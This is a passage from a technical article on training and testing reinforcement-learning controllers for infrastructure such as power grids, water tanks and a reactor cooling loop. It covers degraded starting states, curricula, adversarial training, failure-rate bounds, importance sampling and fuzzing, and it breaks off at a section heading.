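Kakade and Langford analysed the choice of starting states in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). As Tavakoli and colleagues describe the result, training from a more uniform distribution of starting states can, under certain conditions, improve performance when starting from the original distribution.

A short derivation shows why. Let $\rho$ be the distribution of starting states in service and $\mu$ the one used in training. The advantage $A_\pi(s,a)$ is the extra return from taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. For a process with no time limit, the gap between the best policy $\pi^*$ and the trained policy $\pi$ is

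$$J_\rho(\pi^*)-J_\rho(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^*(s)\sum_a \pi^*(a\mid s)\,A_\pi(s,a).$$

Here $d^*(s)$ is the share of time, discounted by $\gamma$, that the best policy spends in state $s$ after starting from $\rho$. Training can't use these weights, because nobody has the best policy yet. It can only reduce the gains that the current policy misses in the states it visits:

$$\varepsilon=\sum_s d_\mu(s)\max_a A_\pi(s,a),$$

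where $d_\mu(s)$ is the discounted share of time that the current policy spends in $s$ after starting from $\mu$. Exchanging one set of weights for the other gives

$$J_\rho(\pi^*)-J_\rho(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s\frac{d^*(s)}{d_\mu(s)}.$$

The last factor is the mismatch coefficient. It is large if the best policy spends time in states that training hardly ever visits. In an invented example, a grid has three kinds of state:

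| State | Best policy in service | Training from nominal starts | Training from mixed starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lines in service | 97% | 99.9% | 70% |
| One line out | 2.8% | 0.099% | 20% |
| Two lines out | 0.2% | 0.001% | 10% |

The largest ratio is 0.2/0.001, or 200, with nominal starts and 97/70, or about 1.4, with mixed starts. Suppose the grid earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. The largest possible return is then 100. With mixed starts, the trained policy's return is guaranteed to be within about 1.4 of the best policy's. With nominal starts, it is only guaranteed to be within 200, which is uninformative because no two returns can differ by more than 100.

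The comparison overstates the benefit of the mixed starts, because it assumes that training reaches the same $\varepsilon$ on a harder set of states. The bound is also a worst case, so a large coefficient doesn't mean that the policy is bad. A developer can also include too few healthy states. If they made up only 2% of training, the coefficient would rise to about 49.

Starting some episodes in a damaged state $s$ ensures that training keeps visiting $s$, however good the policy becomes at avoiding it. Each of these episodes spends at least its first step in $s$, so $d_\mu(s)\ge(1-\gamma)\mu(s)$. Training that starts from nominal states and waits for a fault during the run has no such lower bound.

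### Uniform starts and starts that move outward

The simplest method draws each starting state at random from a fixed range. It needs no tuning, and states from every part of the range appear throughout training. But an untrained policy may fail from nearly all of these starts and learn little from them.

*Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) showed this weakness in simulated robots that earned a reward only on reaching a goal. When starting positions were sampled uniformly in training, a robot arm learned to place a ring on a peg from about 10% of them and to insert a key from about 2%, nearly all of them close to the goal. In a maze, some policies learned to approach the goal from only one side. The few early successes had come from that side, and training extended the same movement to the whole maze.

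Their alternative begins at the goal and works outward:

1. Put one goal state on a list of starts.
2. Run the simulator from the listed states with random actions, 50 steps at a time, until it has produced 10,000 states. Choose 200 of them as new starts.
3. Add 100 starts from earlier rounds, so that the policy doesn't forget them.
4. Train the policy briefly from these 300 starts, recording how often it succeeds from each.
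5. Keep the starts with a success rate between 10% and 90%, and return to step 2.

With this method, controllers learned the ring and key tasks from many distant starts. When Florensa and colleagues removed the filter in step 5, training was slower but still better than with uniform starts. So both the outward growth and the choice of moderately difficult starts helped.

In a plant, the equivalent of the goal is a safe state, such as a full tank with both pumps running. The method assumes that random actions can lead from the goal to every starting state and back again, but random pump commands can only drain or fill a tank, not break or repair a pump. The developer therefore has to set each kind of fault first, then work outward to harder starting states with that fault. With one pump broken, for example, training could begin at a tank level of 4 m and extend down to 0.5 m as the controller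 improves.

A grid controller usually receives a reward at every step, so it learns something even from an episode that ends badly. Moving the starting states outward may therefore help a grid controller less than it helps a robot.

*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) presents a related method that suits physical test rigs, where each reset takes time and labour. The policy drives the system to its next starting state. The algorithm estimates which states the policy is likely to succeed from and picks the one closest to the normal starting point, so the starts move back towards normal as the policy improves. The method requires a system that can always recover from the controller's mistakes. A small rig could meet this condition if mistakes only affect tank levels, but not if they can burst a pipe.

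### Restarts from stored states

Tavakoli and colleagues save states that the policy visits during training and start some later episodes from them. Like other harvested states, these have realistic loadings and tank levels, as long as each saved copy contains the simulator's full state, including timers and counters.

In their experiments, restarts supplied 10% of all training steps. One version chose uniformly among 20,000 recent states. Another favoured states where the network had misjudged what would follow:

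$$\delta_i=r_i+\gamma \hat V(s_i')-\hat V(s_i),\qquad p_i\propto(|\delta_i|+c)^{\alpha}.$$

The error $\delta_i$ is the difference between the network's estimate at state $s_i$ and the reward received plus its estimate for the next state. The constant $c$ gives every state some chance of being selected, and $\alpha$, set to 0.4, controls how strongly the errors affect that chance.

Both versions helped a simulated two-legged robot learn to walk, as measured from its original starting states. Uniform choice did better than error-weighted choice on that task and slightly worse on an easier one, so the results are no reason to prefer error-weighted choice, which is more complicated.

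A third version stored the most successful episodes and restarted training from them. It was tested on a ball-throwing task, and the comparison included only the runs that hit the target by luck early on, about one in ten. All 42 runs with restarts learned to hit the target just under half the time, while 80% of the ordinary runs learned nothing useful. This shows that restarts help a policy build on a rare success, but the comparison did not test whether they help it find one.

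Two of these settings need to change for a plant. Episodes from the uniform and error-weighted restarts lasted ten steps. On a power grid with five-minute steps, that is 50 minutes, which is long enough for an overload to trip a line, but a tank with a broken pump may take sixteen hours to empty. When training cuts an episode short, the algorithm also has to use the neural network's estimate of what would have followed, rather than treat the cut as a failure or a safe ending.

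Because a good policy rarely visits damaged states, the developer should also keep a separate archive of them from early training.

### Weighting towards recent failures

Training can also start more often from states where the controller has recently failed. The obvious rule is to draw start $i$ with probability proportional to $f_i$, the recent failure rate from that start.

This rule can assign most training episodes to starts from which no controller could succeed. Suppose 5 of 100 starts are unrecoverable and the controller fails in 5% of runs from each of the other 95. The unrecoverable starts have a total weight of 5 and the others 4.75, so the unrecoverable starts receive more than half of the episodes. Drawing starts in proportion to $f_i(1-f_i)$ avoids this because the weight is largest at a failure rate of 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%, much like the 10–90% filter of Florensa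 and colleagues.

The new rule can't distinguish an unrecoverable start from a recoverable one that the controller hasn't yet learned to survive, because both have a failure rate of 100%. Some episodes therefore have to draw their starts from every class, regardless of failure rate.

### A curriculum with a fixed share of nominal starts

One way to combine these ideas is to take half of the training steps from nominal starts throughout training. A fifth are spread evenly across all classes of degraded start, and the rest come mostly from classes of moderate difficulty. These shares are initial values for tuning and do not come from a study.

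```
remove the test starts from every class of degraded start
for each class i:
    f[i] = 0.5                      # recent failure rate

repeat until the training budget is spent:

    # Collect B steps in the current round
    until nominal starts have supplied 50% of B:
        run an episode from ordinary operation
    until even starts have supplied 20% of B:
        choose a class, all equally likely
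        run an episode from a start in that class
    until focused starts have supplied 30% of B:
        choose a class in proportion to f[i] * (1 - f[i])
            (if every weight is zero, choose evenly)
        run an episode from a start in that class

    update the policy on all the collected steps

    for each class i with even episodes in this round:
        f[i] = 0.9 * f[i] + 0.1 * (share of them that failed)

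    every 20 rounds, with learning switched off:
        run the policy from fixed monitoring starts
        record nominal and degraded results separately
        save a copy of the policy
```

The procedure counts shares in steps because failed episodes are short. If a nominal episode lasts a week (2,016 five-minute steps) and a degraded one fails after 20 steps, an equal number of each gives degraded starts about 1% of the training steps. The estimates of $f_i$ use only the even episodes, so the focused episodes don't bias them. The monitoring starts should be separate from the final test starts because the developer uses the monitoring results to choose between policies.

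### A reactor cooling loop without its pumps

*Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*, a 2026 conference paper by Montana, Jacobs and colleagues, is the most direct published example of random degraded starting states in a cooling system. A submarine reactor that loses a coolant pump may have to shut down. Alternatively, it can run at reduced power on natural circulation, in which warm coolant rises, cools and sinks without a pump. The flow then depends on the vessel's angle, and a change in angle can overheat the coolant.

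The plant model has two legs, each with a heat exchanger and four heaters that stand for the reactor's power. The controller switches the eight heaters on and off. It observes the tilt, and for each leg the temperature now and at the two previous steps. The reward at each step is

$$r_t=\begin{cases}n_t & \text{if } T_t<T_{\text{limit}}\\ n_t-c & \text{if } T_t\ge T_{\text{limit}}\end{cases}$$

where $n_t$ is the number of heaters on and $c$ is a fixed penalty. The controller therefore earns the most by running as many heaters as it can without reaching the limit.

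Each training episode began at a random temperature and tilt. Every episode also included the loss of the pumps, so even a cool, level start was a degraded state for the reactor as a whole. Montana and colleagues then tested the policy from cold and over-temperature starts and published results at tilts of 35 and 50 degrees. They report that it kept the temperature below the limit from every start, which for the over-temperature starts must mean that it brought the temperature back below the limit. The policy ran fewer heaters in episodes that started hot.

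They also changed conditions during a run. First they tilted the vessel from level to 35 degrees, a disturbance that heated one leg. Later they reduced a heat exchanger's cooling capacity, which is a parameter change. The policy responded each time by switching off more heaters. The run included each change only once, in that order.

A second policy was trained to handle measurement error, using temperature readings that could be wrong by up to 1 K. An algorithm chose the errors to push the readings towards values at which the best action was unclear. In tests with errors of 4 K, this policy still held the true temperature below the limit after the initial swing. With larger errors it exceeded the limit, but its reward fell more slowly than that of the policy trained on exact readings.

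A third policy, trained with random errors, became too cautious. It ran fewer heaters near the temperature limit, and its network predicted penalties at temperatures well short of the limit. Montana and colleagues suggest that the chosen errors made the controller's actions more varied in training, so it saw more of the possible states, while the random-error network had to extrapolate to states it hadn't visited. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

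The study does not measure the value of random starts, because it has no comparison policy trained from a single starting temperature and tilt. It also reports no failure rate over a large sample of starts, and all the results come from a simplified simulation.

Montana and colleagues fitted a decision tree to the policy's choices, a check worth copying, and found that the policy would turn on all the heaters if one leg were much hotter than the other. They consider this tolerable because the physics of the model prevent such a difference. But a fault that the model leaves out, such as a blockage in one leg, might produce it. Starting the simulator with the legs at very different temperatures would show how the policy behaves, although finding out whether the real loop could reach that state would require a better model.

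### Easing the protection rules on a grid

Ramapuram Matavalam and colleagues trained their switching controller on the 14-substation grid with a curriculum that changed the rules for disconnecting overloaded lines, which are parameters of the plant, and the penalty for overloads in the reward. The curriculum did not change the starting states.

| Level | When an overloaded line disconnects | Overload penalty factor |
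|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never, in practice | 1 |
| 2 | After 15 steps above twice its rating | 5 |
| 3 | After 3 steps above its rating, or at once above 1.5 times | 10 |

The ratings stayed the same, so the controller lost reward for an overload even when the line remained in service. Training moved up a level once the controller could run the grid for more than 1,000 steps in at least 25 of the 50 training weeks, which happened after 6,000 and 14,000 of the 30,000 episodes.

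In tests under the level 3 rules, the controller completed 120 of 150 unseen weeks. A controller trained only at level 3 mostly failed within 500 steps, or less than two days. This comparison shows that the curriculum worked as a whole, but not which part of it was responsible. A training run that eased the protection rules but kept the penalty factor at 10 could separate their effects.

Their explanation for the gain is that, under strict rules, a grid run by a poor policy fails within a few steps of an overload, so the policy gets very little experience of stressed conditions. Eased rules let the episode continue. Starting episodes from saved overloads would also supply that experience, and the developer would not have to train the controller on a grid whose lines never trip.

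### Training against an attacker

Earlier work damaged the grid during the run. Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, trained a second neural network to make a grid controller fail by disconnecting lines. They applied it to a competition-winning controller on a grid with 36 substations and 59 lines. The attacker could disconnect a line every 50 steps, choosing from about a sixth of the lines.

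The table gives the average number of steps survived, out of a maximum of 864.

| Training | No attacks | Random attacks | Learned attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 738 | 65 | 46 |
| With random attacks | 746 | 102 | 24 |
| With learned attacks | 864 | 308 | 333 |

Training against the learned attacker improved the controller in all three tests, including the one without attacks, so practice on damage need not worsen normal operation. Training against random attacks gave almost none of this benefit. Both kinds of training followed the same schedule, so extra training time is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the tests covered only ten scenarios.

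Pan and colleagues made two choices that a developer of degraded starting states will also face. They excluded lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout, which avoids training on hopeless cases but also means the results don't cover them. They also began with 100 rounds of ordinary training, because an untrained controller learned poorly under attack.

### Fixed and varied starts in a wildfire simulation

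*Brittle by Design?* (Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of fixed and varied starting conditions, though it is about firefighting rather than infrastructure. Its learned controller assigns tactics to ten aircraft every ten minutes. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the fire escaped the region.

One controller trained only on a fire that started at the same point each time. It scored 0.927 on that fire, but −0.069 when the ignition point varied within an area of 4 km². A controller trained on varied ignition points scored 0.017 on the varied test. Both scores on that test are low because the fleet was too small for most of the fires, and even the better controller contained only about 15% of them. The fixed-start controller still beat random tactics, which scored −0.122, so it had learned something general as well as the details of one fire.

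Çetinkaya and colleagues also compared a controller trained only on an easier scenario with one trained on this harder scenario. The easy-trained controller contained 98% of the fires in the easier scenario but did no better than random tactics in the harder one. The hard-trained controller contained 95.5% of the fires in the easier scenario. In a third scenario that neither had seen, the easy-trained controller scored 0.381, random tactics 0.420 and the hard-trained controller 0.785. Controllers seem to have learned more from hard starts than from easy ones, even though most of the hard starts ended in failure.

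The order of training mattered as well. All the controllers below trained on both scenarios for a total of 150,000 episodes.

| Order of training | Average score over both scenarios |
|---|---|
| Both scenarios throughout | 0.495 |
| Short warm-up on the easier, then the harder | 0.482 |
| Half on the easier, then half on the harder | 0.467 |

Çetinkaya and colleagues suggest that the controllers trained in sequence partly forgot the first scenario. The differences are small, and the researchers appear to have trained each controller only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

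This seems to conflict with the success of the grid curriculum, which also went from easy to hard. The difference may be that the grid controller never again had to run a grid with eased protection, so forgetting that level did not hurt its performance, whereas the wildfire controllers were tested on both scenarios. An infrastructure controller also needs to retain what it learned first, because it will run a healthy plant most of the time. That favours mixing nominal and degraded starts throughout training over moving from one to the other.

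### Reading the training curves

A training curve usually plots the average score over the starts the curriculum is currently using, so it is hard to interpret. The score of Ramapuram Matavalam and colleagues' controller dropped each time training moved up a level, although the controller was no worse than before. In the wildfire study, the fixed-start controller finished training with a score of 0.895 and the varied-start controller with −0.008, yet the varied-start controller was better on varied fires. A developer needs separate curves measured from starts that stay the same throughout training, with one curve for nominal operation and one for each class of damage.

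Every comparison should use several random seeds and the same number of simulated steps, including any steps run before the controller takes over. One useful ablation replaces the curriculum with a constant mixture that has the same overall share of each class of starting state. If the constant mixture does equally well, the benefit came from covering those states, and the developer can keep the shares constant.

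#### Lost performance in normal operation

Performance from nominal starts can rise early in training and then fall while performance from degraded starts keeps improving. The developer can compare the final policy with one trained only from nominal starts, then repeat the curriculum with a larger network. If the larger network prevents the decline, the original was too small to handle both kinds of state. If it doesn't, a missing measurement may be forcing the controller to treat healthy and damaged plants alike, which the developer can test by adding that measurement to the observations. Raising the share of nominal starts is the simplest remedy, but it can leave the underlying problem in place.

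#### Excessive caution

A cautious policy may rarely fail, so its failure-rate curve can look good even as its performance in nominal operation gets worse. For example, it may do more switching, hold more generation in reserve or run fewer heaters. The monitoring runs therefore need to record nominal performance as well as failures.

Degraded starts are only one possible cause of a policy's caution. In the reactor study, policies trained with random measurement errors differed in caution from those trained with chosen errors, which suggests that the errors caused the difference rather than the starts. To separate the causes, the developer can train one policy without measurement errors and another with degraded starts as frequent as they are in real operation. A heavy penalty for failure can also make a policy cautious and is worth testing in a separate run.

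#### Time wasted on unrecoverable starts

A curriculum may waste training steps on one class of starting states if the failure rate for that class stays at 100% throughout training while its share of the steps grows. An ablation can test for this by removing the class and giving its steps to the others. If the controller then does better on the other classes, and would have failed on the removed class anyway, the steps spent on that class were wasted.

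A flat curve does not prove that a start is unrecoverable; that takes a separate analysis. The wildfire results are a reason not to remove starts too readily, since the controller trained on the scenario in which most fires escaped transferred better.

Hopeless starts can also teach the controller to black out the grid. Suppose an overloaded grid earns −10 a step and a blackout earns a single −100. Without discounting, a controller that expects more than ten further steps of overload gets a higher total reward by blacking out the grid at once. It may then do the same from starts it could have saved. In the monitoring runs, episodes would get shorter while the average reward improved. A larger blackout penalty corrects this, though it may also make the controller more cautious elsewhere.

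#### Adaptation to simulator errors

The success rate for one class of starting states may jump suddenly, often when the controller begins using an unfamiliar action. For example, a controller might learn to reconnect a fallen line at once because the reset left the reconnection delay at zero. Florensa and colleagues found that their robot arms learned to exploit contact with objects instead of avoiding it. They saw this as a strength of the method, and for a robot it may be, but on a plant any unexpected behaviour needs to be checked against the real equipment.

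Slow adaptation to the simulator's errors is harder to spot because the training curve keeps rising. The developer can run saved copies of the policy in a second model, such as a pressure-driven version of a demand-driven water network. If the scores in the two models rise together at first and then separate, the policy has probably begun to learn the first simulator's errors. Repeating the training after correcting the suspected error shows how much of the improvement depended on it.

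## Measuring failure rates and searching for failing starts

A tester with a trained policy and a supply of degraded starts can estimate how often the policy fails or search for the starts where it fails. Estimating the failure rate requires starts drawn by a known rule, because otherwise it is unclear what population of starts the rate applies to. When searching for failures, the tester can choose starts in any way that turns them up, including by using the result of one run to choose the next.

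*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats measuring failure rates and searching for failures as separate tasks. It calls the failure probability important for acceptance and certification, and distinguishes finding any failure from finding the most likely one.

The fraction of runs that fail during a search doesn't measure the controller's failure rate. Suppose a pump controller fails only when one pump is broken and the tank level is between 0.50 and 0.55 m, and these conditions make up 0.1% of all starts. A random sample of 5,000 starts would produce about five failures. A search that finds one failure and then tries small variations on it might record 1,000 failures in 5,000 runs, but that 20% depends mainly on how long the search stayed near the first failure. A search that never tries those tank levels would find no failures, which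 isn't evidence of a low rate either.

### Defining a failure

The tester should define failure before the first run. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, propose a definition for black-box controllers, where the tester sees only the inputs and outputs. An episode fails if the controller misses its goal or if its safety violations add up to more than an allowed budget $d$:

$$F=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the goal is missed or } \sum_t c(s_t,a_t)>d\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

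Here $c(s_t,a_t)$ is the size of the violation at step $t$. Both conditions are necessary, because a controller that fails early has little time to accumulate violations. Suppose controller A overloads a line for 10 steps and then blacks out the grid, while controller B completes the week with 20 overloaded steps. A looks safer if we count only overloaded steps. If a controller must complete the week with at most 30 overloaded steps, only B passes.

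Odd-looking actions do not reliably show that a controller has failed. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, forced a simulated car to steer hard left or right at random moments. Forcing one decision in 100 caused no collisions in 1,000 runs, and forcing half of them caused collisions in only 11.5% of runs. Likewise, a strange switching action on a grid matters only if an overload or lost demand follows.

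### Keeping the test starts separate

The test starts must be new to the policy. Two states saved five minutes apart in the same simulated run are almost identical, so a random split may put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Holding out whole days, storms or fault combinations is safer. For example, every start with lines 4 and 7 out of service could go into the test set.

The developer can't take the final failure rate from the monitoring starts either, because the policy that scored best on them did so partly by luck. The test set has the same problem if the developer retrains after seeing the results, so each new round of testing needs newly drawn starting states.

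### Putting an upper bound on the failure rate

Zero failures in a test does not mean a failure rate of zero. GS and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is exact for any number of runs. For $k$ failures in $n$ independent starts, the 95% upper bound is the failure rate $p$ at which a result this good or better would have only a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}=0.05.$$

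With no failures this reduces to $(1-p)^n=0.05$, so $p=1-0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$.

| Starts | Failures | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 0.33% | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.1% |

A controller can easily pass a small test by luck. One that fails from 0.5% of starts has a 22% chance of getting through a test of 300 starts without a failure.

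The more familiar formula, the observed rate plus or minus $1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives a zero-width interval when there are no failures. GS and colleagues reject it because its intervals are too narrow when the true rate is close to 0 or 1.

The bound assumes that the runs are independent. GS and colleagues therefore draw a new starting state and new noise for every episode, and fully reset the simulator in between. Their experiments systematically vary the noise in measurements and actions, and use random starts only to keep the runs independent. Runs in a plant test can easily be dependent. Suppose 300 starts come from ten simulated storms, 30 from each, and starts from the same storm tend to pass or fail together. If they always do, the test has only ten independent results, and the upper bound with no failures is 26% instead of 1%.

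A bound also applies only to the distribution from which the starts were drawn. Sayyed and Sinha (2026), in *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control*, ran an aircraft controller from 1,000 random initial flight conditions and report that it consistently reached the target attitude. If none of those runs failed, the upper bound is 0.3% for flight conditions drawn from the same ranges, but there is no bound for conditions outside them. Similarly, testing a grid controller only with single outages gives no bound for multiple simultaneous outages. Adding more runs also does not correct errors in the plant model.

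If the tester bounds the failure rates of several policies and reports the best, each bound needs a stricter confidence level. With 20 policies, allowing each bound a 0.25% chance of being wrong, instead of 5%, keeps the chance that any of them is wrong below 5%. The upper bound on the failure rate after 300 runs without a failure then rises from 1% to 2%.

Some results are averages, such as the share of demand served. For a quantity that always lies between $a$ and $b$, GS and colleagues use Hoeffding's lower bound on the true average:

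$$\mu\ge\hat\mu-(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the measured average and $\delta$ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. If a controller serves 98% of demand on average over 300 starts, the true average is at least 91%. With 3,000 starts it is at least 95.8%. Ten times as many runs shrink this margin only by a factor of about three, whereas they shrink the bound from a clean pass/fail test by a factor of ten.

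### Testing several training seeds

All of these bounds describe one saved policy. Retraining the same network with a different random seed can produce a policy that behaves quite differently, so a claim about a training method, such as a curriculum, needs evidence from training runs with several seeds.

Suppose five seeds produce policies with failure rates of 0.5%, 0.6%, 0.7%, 0.8% and 12%. The average is 2.9% and the median is 0.7%, but neither shows that four runs worked and one did not, so the tester should publish all five figures. Pooling the runs would be a mistake, because 300 starts for each of five policies are not 1,500 independent tests of the method. Even if all five policies had done well, the 95% upper bound on the share of bad seeds would be 45%.

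The other seeds' results matter less to an operator who is about to install a single policy. The developer can choose the seed that performs best on the monitoring starts and then measure that policy's failure rate on the test starts.

### Combining the classes into one rate

A test with a fixed number of starts in each severity class gives a failure rate per class. To estimate the rate in service, the tester weights each class by how often it occurs:

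$$\hat P=\sum_i W_i\,\hat p_i.$$

The weights below are those of the 20-line grid with independent outages, and the failure rates are invented.

| Class | Weight | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No line out | 90.5% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| One line out | 9.1% | 5% | 0.46% |
| Two lines out | 0.43% | 40% | 0.17% |
| Total | | | 0.7% |

The unweighted average of the three failure rates is 15%, about twenty times as high. The figures answer different questions:

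| Figure | Question |
|---|---|
| 0.7% | How often would the controller fail if it took over at a random moment? |
| 40% | How often does it fail when two lines are already out? |
| 15% | How often would it fail on a grid that spent a third of its time in each class? |

The 15% figure has little practical meaning because no grid is run with two lines out a third of the time. An operator who plans to switch the controller on only after a double outage needs the 40% figure. It is also useful to know that single outages cause nearly two-thirds of the expected failures, even though the controller handles single outages far better than double ones.

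The total failure rate depends on the weights as well as the test. With the weights from the earlier storm example, the same three failure rates still give a total of about 0.7%. But in that example three or more lines are out 0.33% of the time, and the test includes no such starts. If the controller always failed from them, the total would be about 1.0%. With independent outages, these untested starts could add at most 0.013 percentage points.

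The total needs a confidence bound as well. Suppose the rates came from 1,000 starts in each class, with 1, 50 and 400 failures. A cautious tester would bound each class at 98.3% confidence, which keeps the chance that any of the three bounds is wrong below 5%. The upper bounds are then about 0.6%, 6.7% and 43%, and their weighted total is 1.3%. Nearly three-quarters of the gap between the 0.7% estimate and the 1.3% bound comes from the intact grid, because one failure in 1,000 runs leaves that rate very uncertain and the class has by far the largest weight. Running more starts from the intact grid would therefore do the most to narrow the gap.

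### Oversampling rare starts without biasing the rate

Class weights are a simple case of importance sampling. The tester draws starts with whatever probabilities $q(s)$ are convenient, then corrects each result by the probability $p(s)$ of that start in service:

$$\hat P=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(s_i)}{q(s_i)}F_i.$$

If double outages make up 20% of starts in the test but 0.43% in service, each failure after a double outage counts as about 0.02 of a failure. The estimate is unbiased as long as $q$ is above zero for every start from which the controller might fail in service.

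The choice of $q$ affects how many runs the tester needs. If the controller fails from start $s$ with probability $f(s)$, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac1n\left(\sum_s\frac{p(s)^2f(s)}{q(s)}-P^2\right),$$

which is smallest when $q(s)$ is proportional to $p(s)\sqrt{f(s)}$. For the three classes above, the best shares are about 55% of starts with no line out, 39% with one and 5% with two. The tester then needs just over a third as many runs as with starts drawn at their service probabilities. Someone who only wants to see failures would do something quite different and draw nothing but double outages, because two in five of those runs fail.

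Clopper–Pearson does not apply to weighted results, because the failures no longer count equally. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) instead uses an inequality that accounts for the observed variance to certify the failure probability of a whole set of starting states from a finite number of weighted runs. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) tries to use one method to find failures, identify the most likely one and estimate the failure rate. The method finds individual failures as it builds up its estimate of where failures lie. It needs the probabilities of the inputs to identify the most likely failure and estimate the rate, but not to find failures.

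### Fuzzing

Fuzzing is a search method from software testing that makes small random changes to an input and keeps the promising results. For a learned controller, the input is the starting state. The version below adapts the algorithm in Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, and adds a check that the plant can reach the starting state.

```
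draw N starts at random
for each start s:
    R[s] = return of the controller from s
    E[s] = |R[s] - return from a slightly changed copy of s|
    put a copy of s in the pool

repeat until the test budget is spent:
    pick s from the pool, in proportion to E[s]
    t = a slightly changed copy of s
    if the plant could not reach t: discard t and pick again
    run the controller from t
    if it fails:
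        save t in the list of failures
    else if its return is lower than R[s]:
        work out E[t] and put a copy of t in the pool
```

$E$ measures how much a small change in the start alters the return. It tends to be large near a boundary between success and failure, so the search does more of its runs there. Keeping the starts with lower returns gradually moves the pool towards failing starts, even before any run has failed.

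"Slightly changed" is easy to define for a tank level or a water temperature, but not for a line that is either in or out of service. One option is to replace an outage with another at the same substation. As with resets, it is safer to change the history (the fault, the hour, the demand or the time since the fault) and have the simulator recompute the state than to edit the state directly.

### What the MDPFuzz replication found

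Pang and colleagues introduced MDPFuzz, a fuzzer for trained policies. It changes only the starting state, because changing a state partway through a run could break the run's continuity. They also require that an ideal controller could avoid failure from the changed start. In twelve-hour searches, MDPFuzz found more than 80 failing sequences for each policy they tested.

MDPFuzz's main innovation was coverage guidance. It keeps starts with lower returns, but also starts that lead to unfamiliar sequences of states, much as software fuzzers prioritise inputs that reach new parts of a program. A statistical model estimates how familiar each sequence is. Pang and colleagues reported that this guidance helped find more failures.

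Mazouni and colleagues reimplemented the method and compared it with random testing and with a fuzzer that has no coverage guidance. They used seven tasks: aircraft collision avoidance, simulated driving, a walking robot, cooperative navigation, pole balancing, a lunar lander and a taxi on a grid. None of the tasks involved an infrastructure plant. They ran 5,000 tests per method on each task and repeated the comparison with five random seeds (three for driving).

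MDPFuzz and a plain fuzzer without coverage guidance both found more failures than random testing on six of the seven tasks. Coverage guidance did not help on any task. The plain fuzzer found 175% more failures than MDPFuzz in collision avoidance, 33% more in driving, and at least as many on every other task. The coverage calculations also more than doubled the total running time on every task except driving. Varying the statistical model's settings across twenty combinations made no significant difference in most cases.

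The lunar lander was the exception to the fuzzers' success, with all three methods doing equally well. Mazouni and colleagues had expected fuzzing to do better, because a scan of four million starts showed that the failures were clustered. They did not find out why it didn't. The lander's policy was also the hardest to break, with a failure rate of about 0.5%. One task is weak evidence, but it suggests that fuzzing may not beat random testing when a controller rarely fails.

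The fuzzers may also find a narrower range of failures. In driving and cooperative navigation, random testing seemed to find failures of many kinds, while the fuzzers concentrated on a few clusters. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from two-dimensional plots of data with up to 406 dimensions. It fits a warning in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) that methods built to find individual failures tend to converge on a single one. A tester can reduce the problem by starting a separate search in each class of fault and grouping similar failures before counting them.

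Mazouni and colleagues also found a bug in the original code that anyone testing from chosen starting states could repeat. In the cooperative navigation task, the program put a reference to each starting state in the pool instead of a copy. The stored state then changed as the simulation ran, so the pool filled up with final states. Because the task was already over in those states, runs from them ended almost at once. With the bugs in that task fixed, the fuzzer completed fewer than half as many tests in the same time, and the advantage of coverage guidance disappeared. The flawed versions reproduced the original result, which suggests that the original evaluation had these bugs.

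In the walking-robot task, about 20% of the changes left the starting state unchanged. A tester can catch this by checking that each new start differs from the one it was made from. The tester can also rerun a few stored starts to check that they give the same results as before.

### Predicting failures from weaker policies

When failures are very rare, a search has almost no examples to learn from. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), by Uesato and colleagues, trained a failure predictor on weaker versions of the same agent, which fail more often. The predictor estimates the probability that the agent will fail from a given starting situation. The tester can then run the final agent from the situations with the highest predicted risk.

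The same predictor can help estimate the failure rate if the tester uses it to choose the sampling probabilities and then applies importance weights. In simulated driving and humanoid control, Uesato and colleagues found failures and estimated failure rates several orders of magnitude faster than with plain random sampling. They also showed that random sampling could find no failures at all, sometimes even when it used as much computing as training had.

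The developer of a plant controller already has weaker versions of the policy, saved throughout training. The method assumes that the final policy fails from the same kinds of start as these early ones. Pang and colleagues object that this reliance on past training data limits the discovery of new kinds of failure, which seems fair. For example, an early grid policy may fail because it ignores overloads, and those failures would not reveal that the final policy fails because it relies on a reconnection that the real grid would not allow.

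Wrong predictions do the most damage to the estimated failure rate. If the predictor assigns almost no risk to a group of starts that do fail, the tester will probably never sample them, and the estimate will be too low but look precise. A safeguard is to draw a fifth of the starts with the probabilities they have in service, regardless of the predictor. Every start that occurs in service then has some chance of selection, and no failure counts for more than five times what it would if all starts were drawn this way.

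### Bad starts behind a good average

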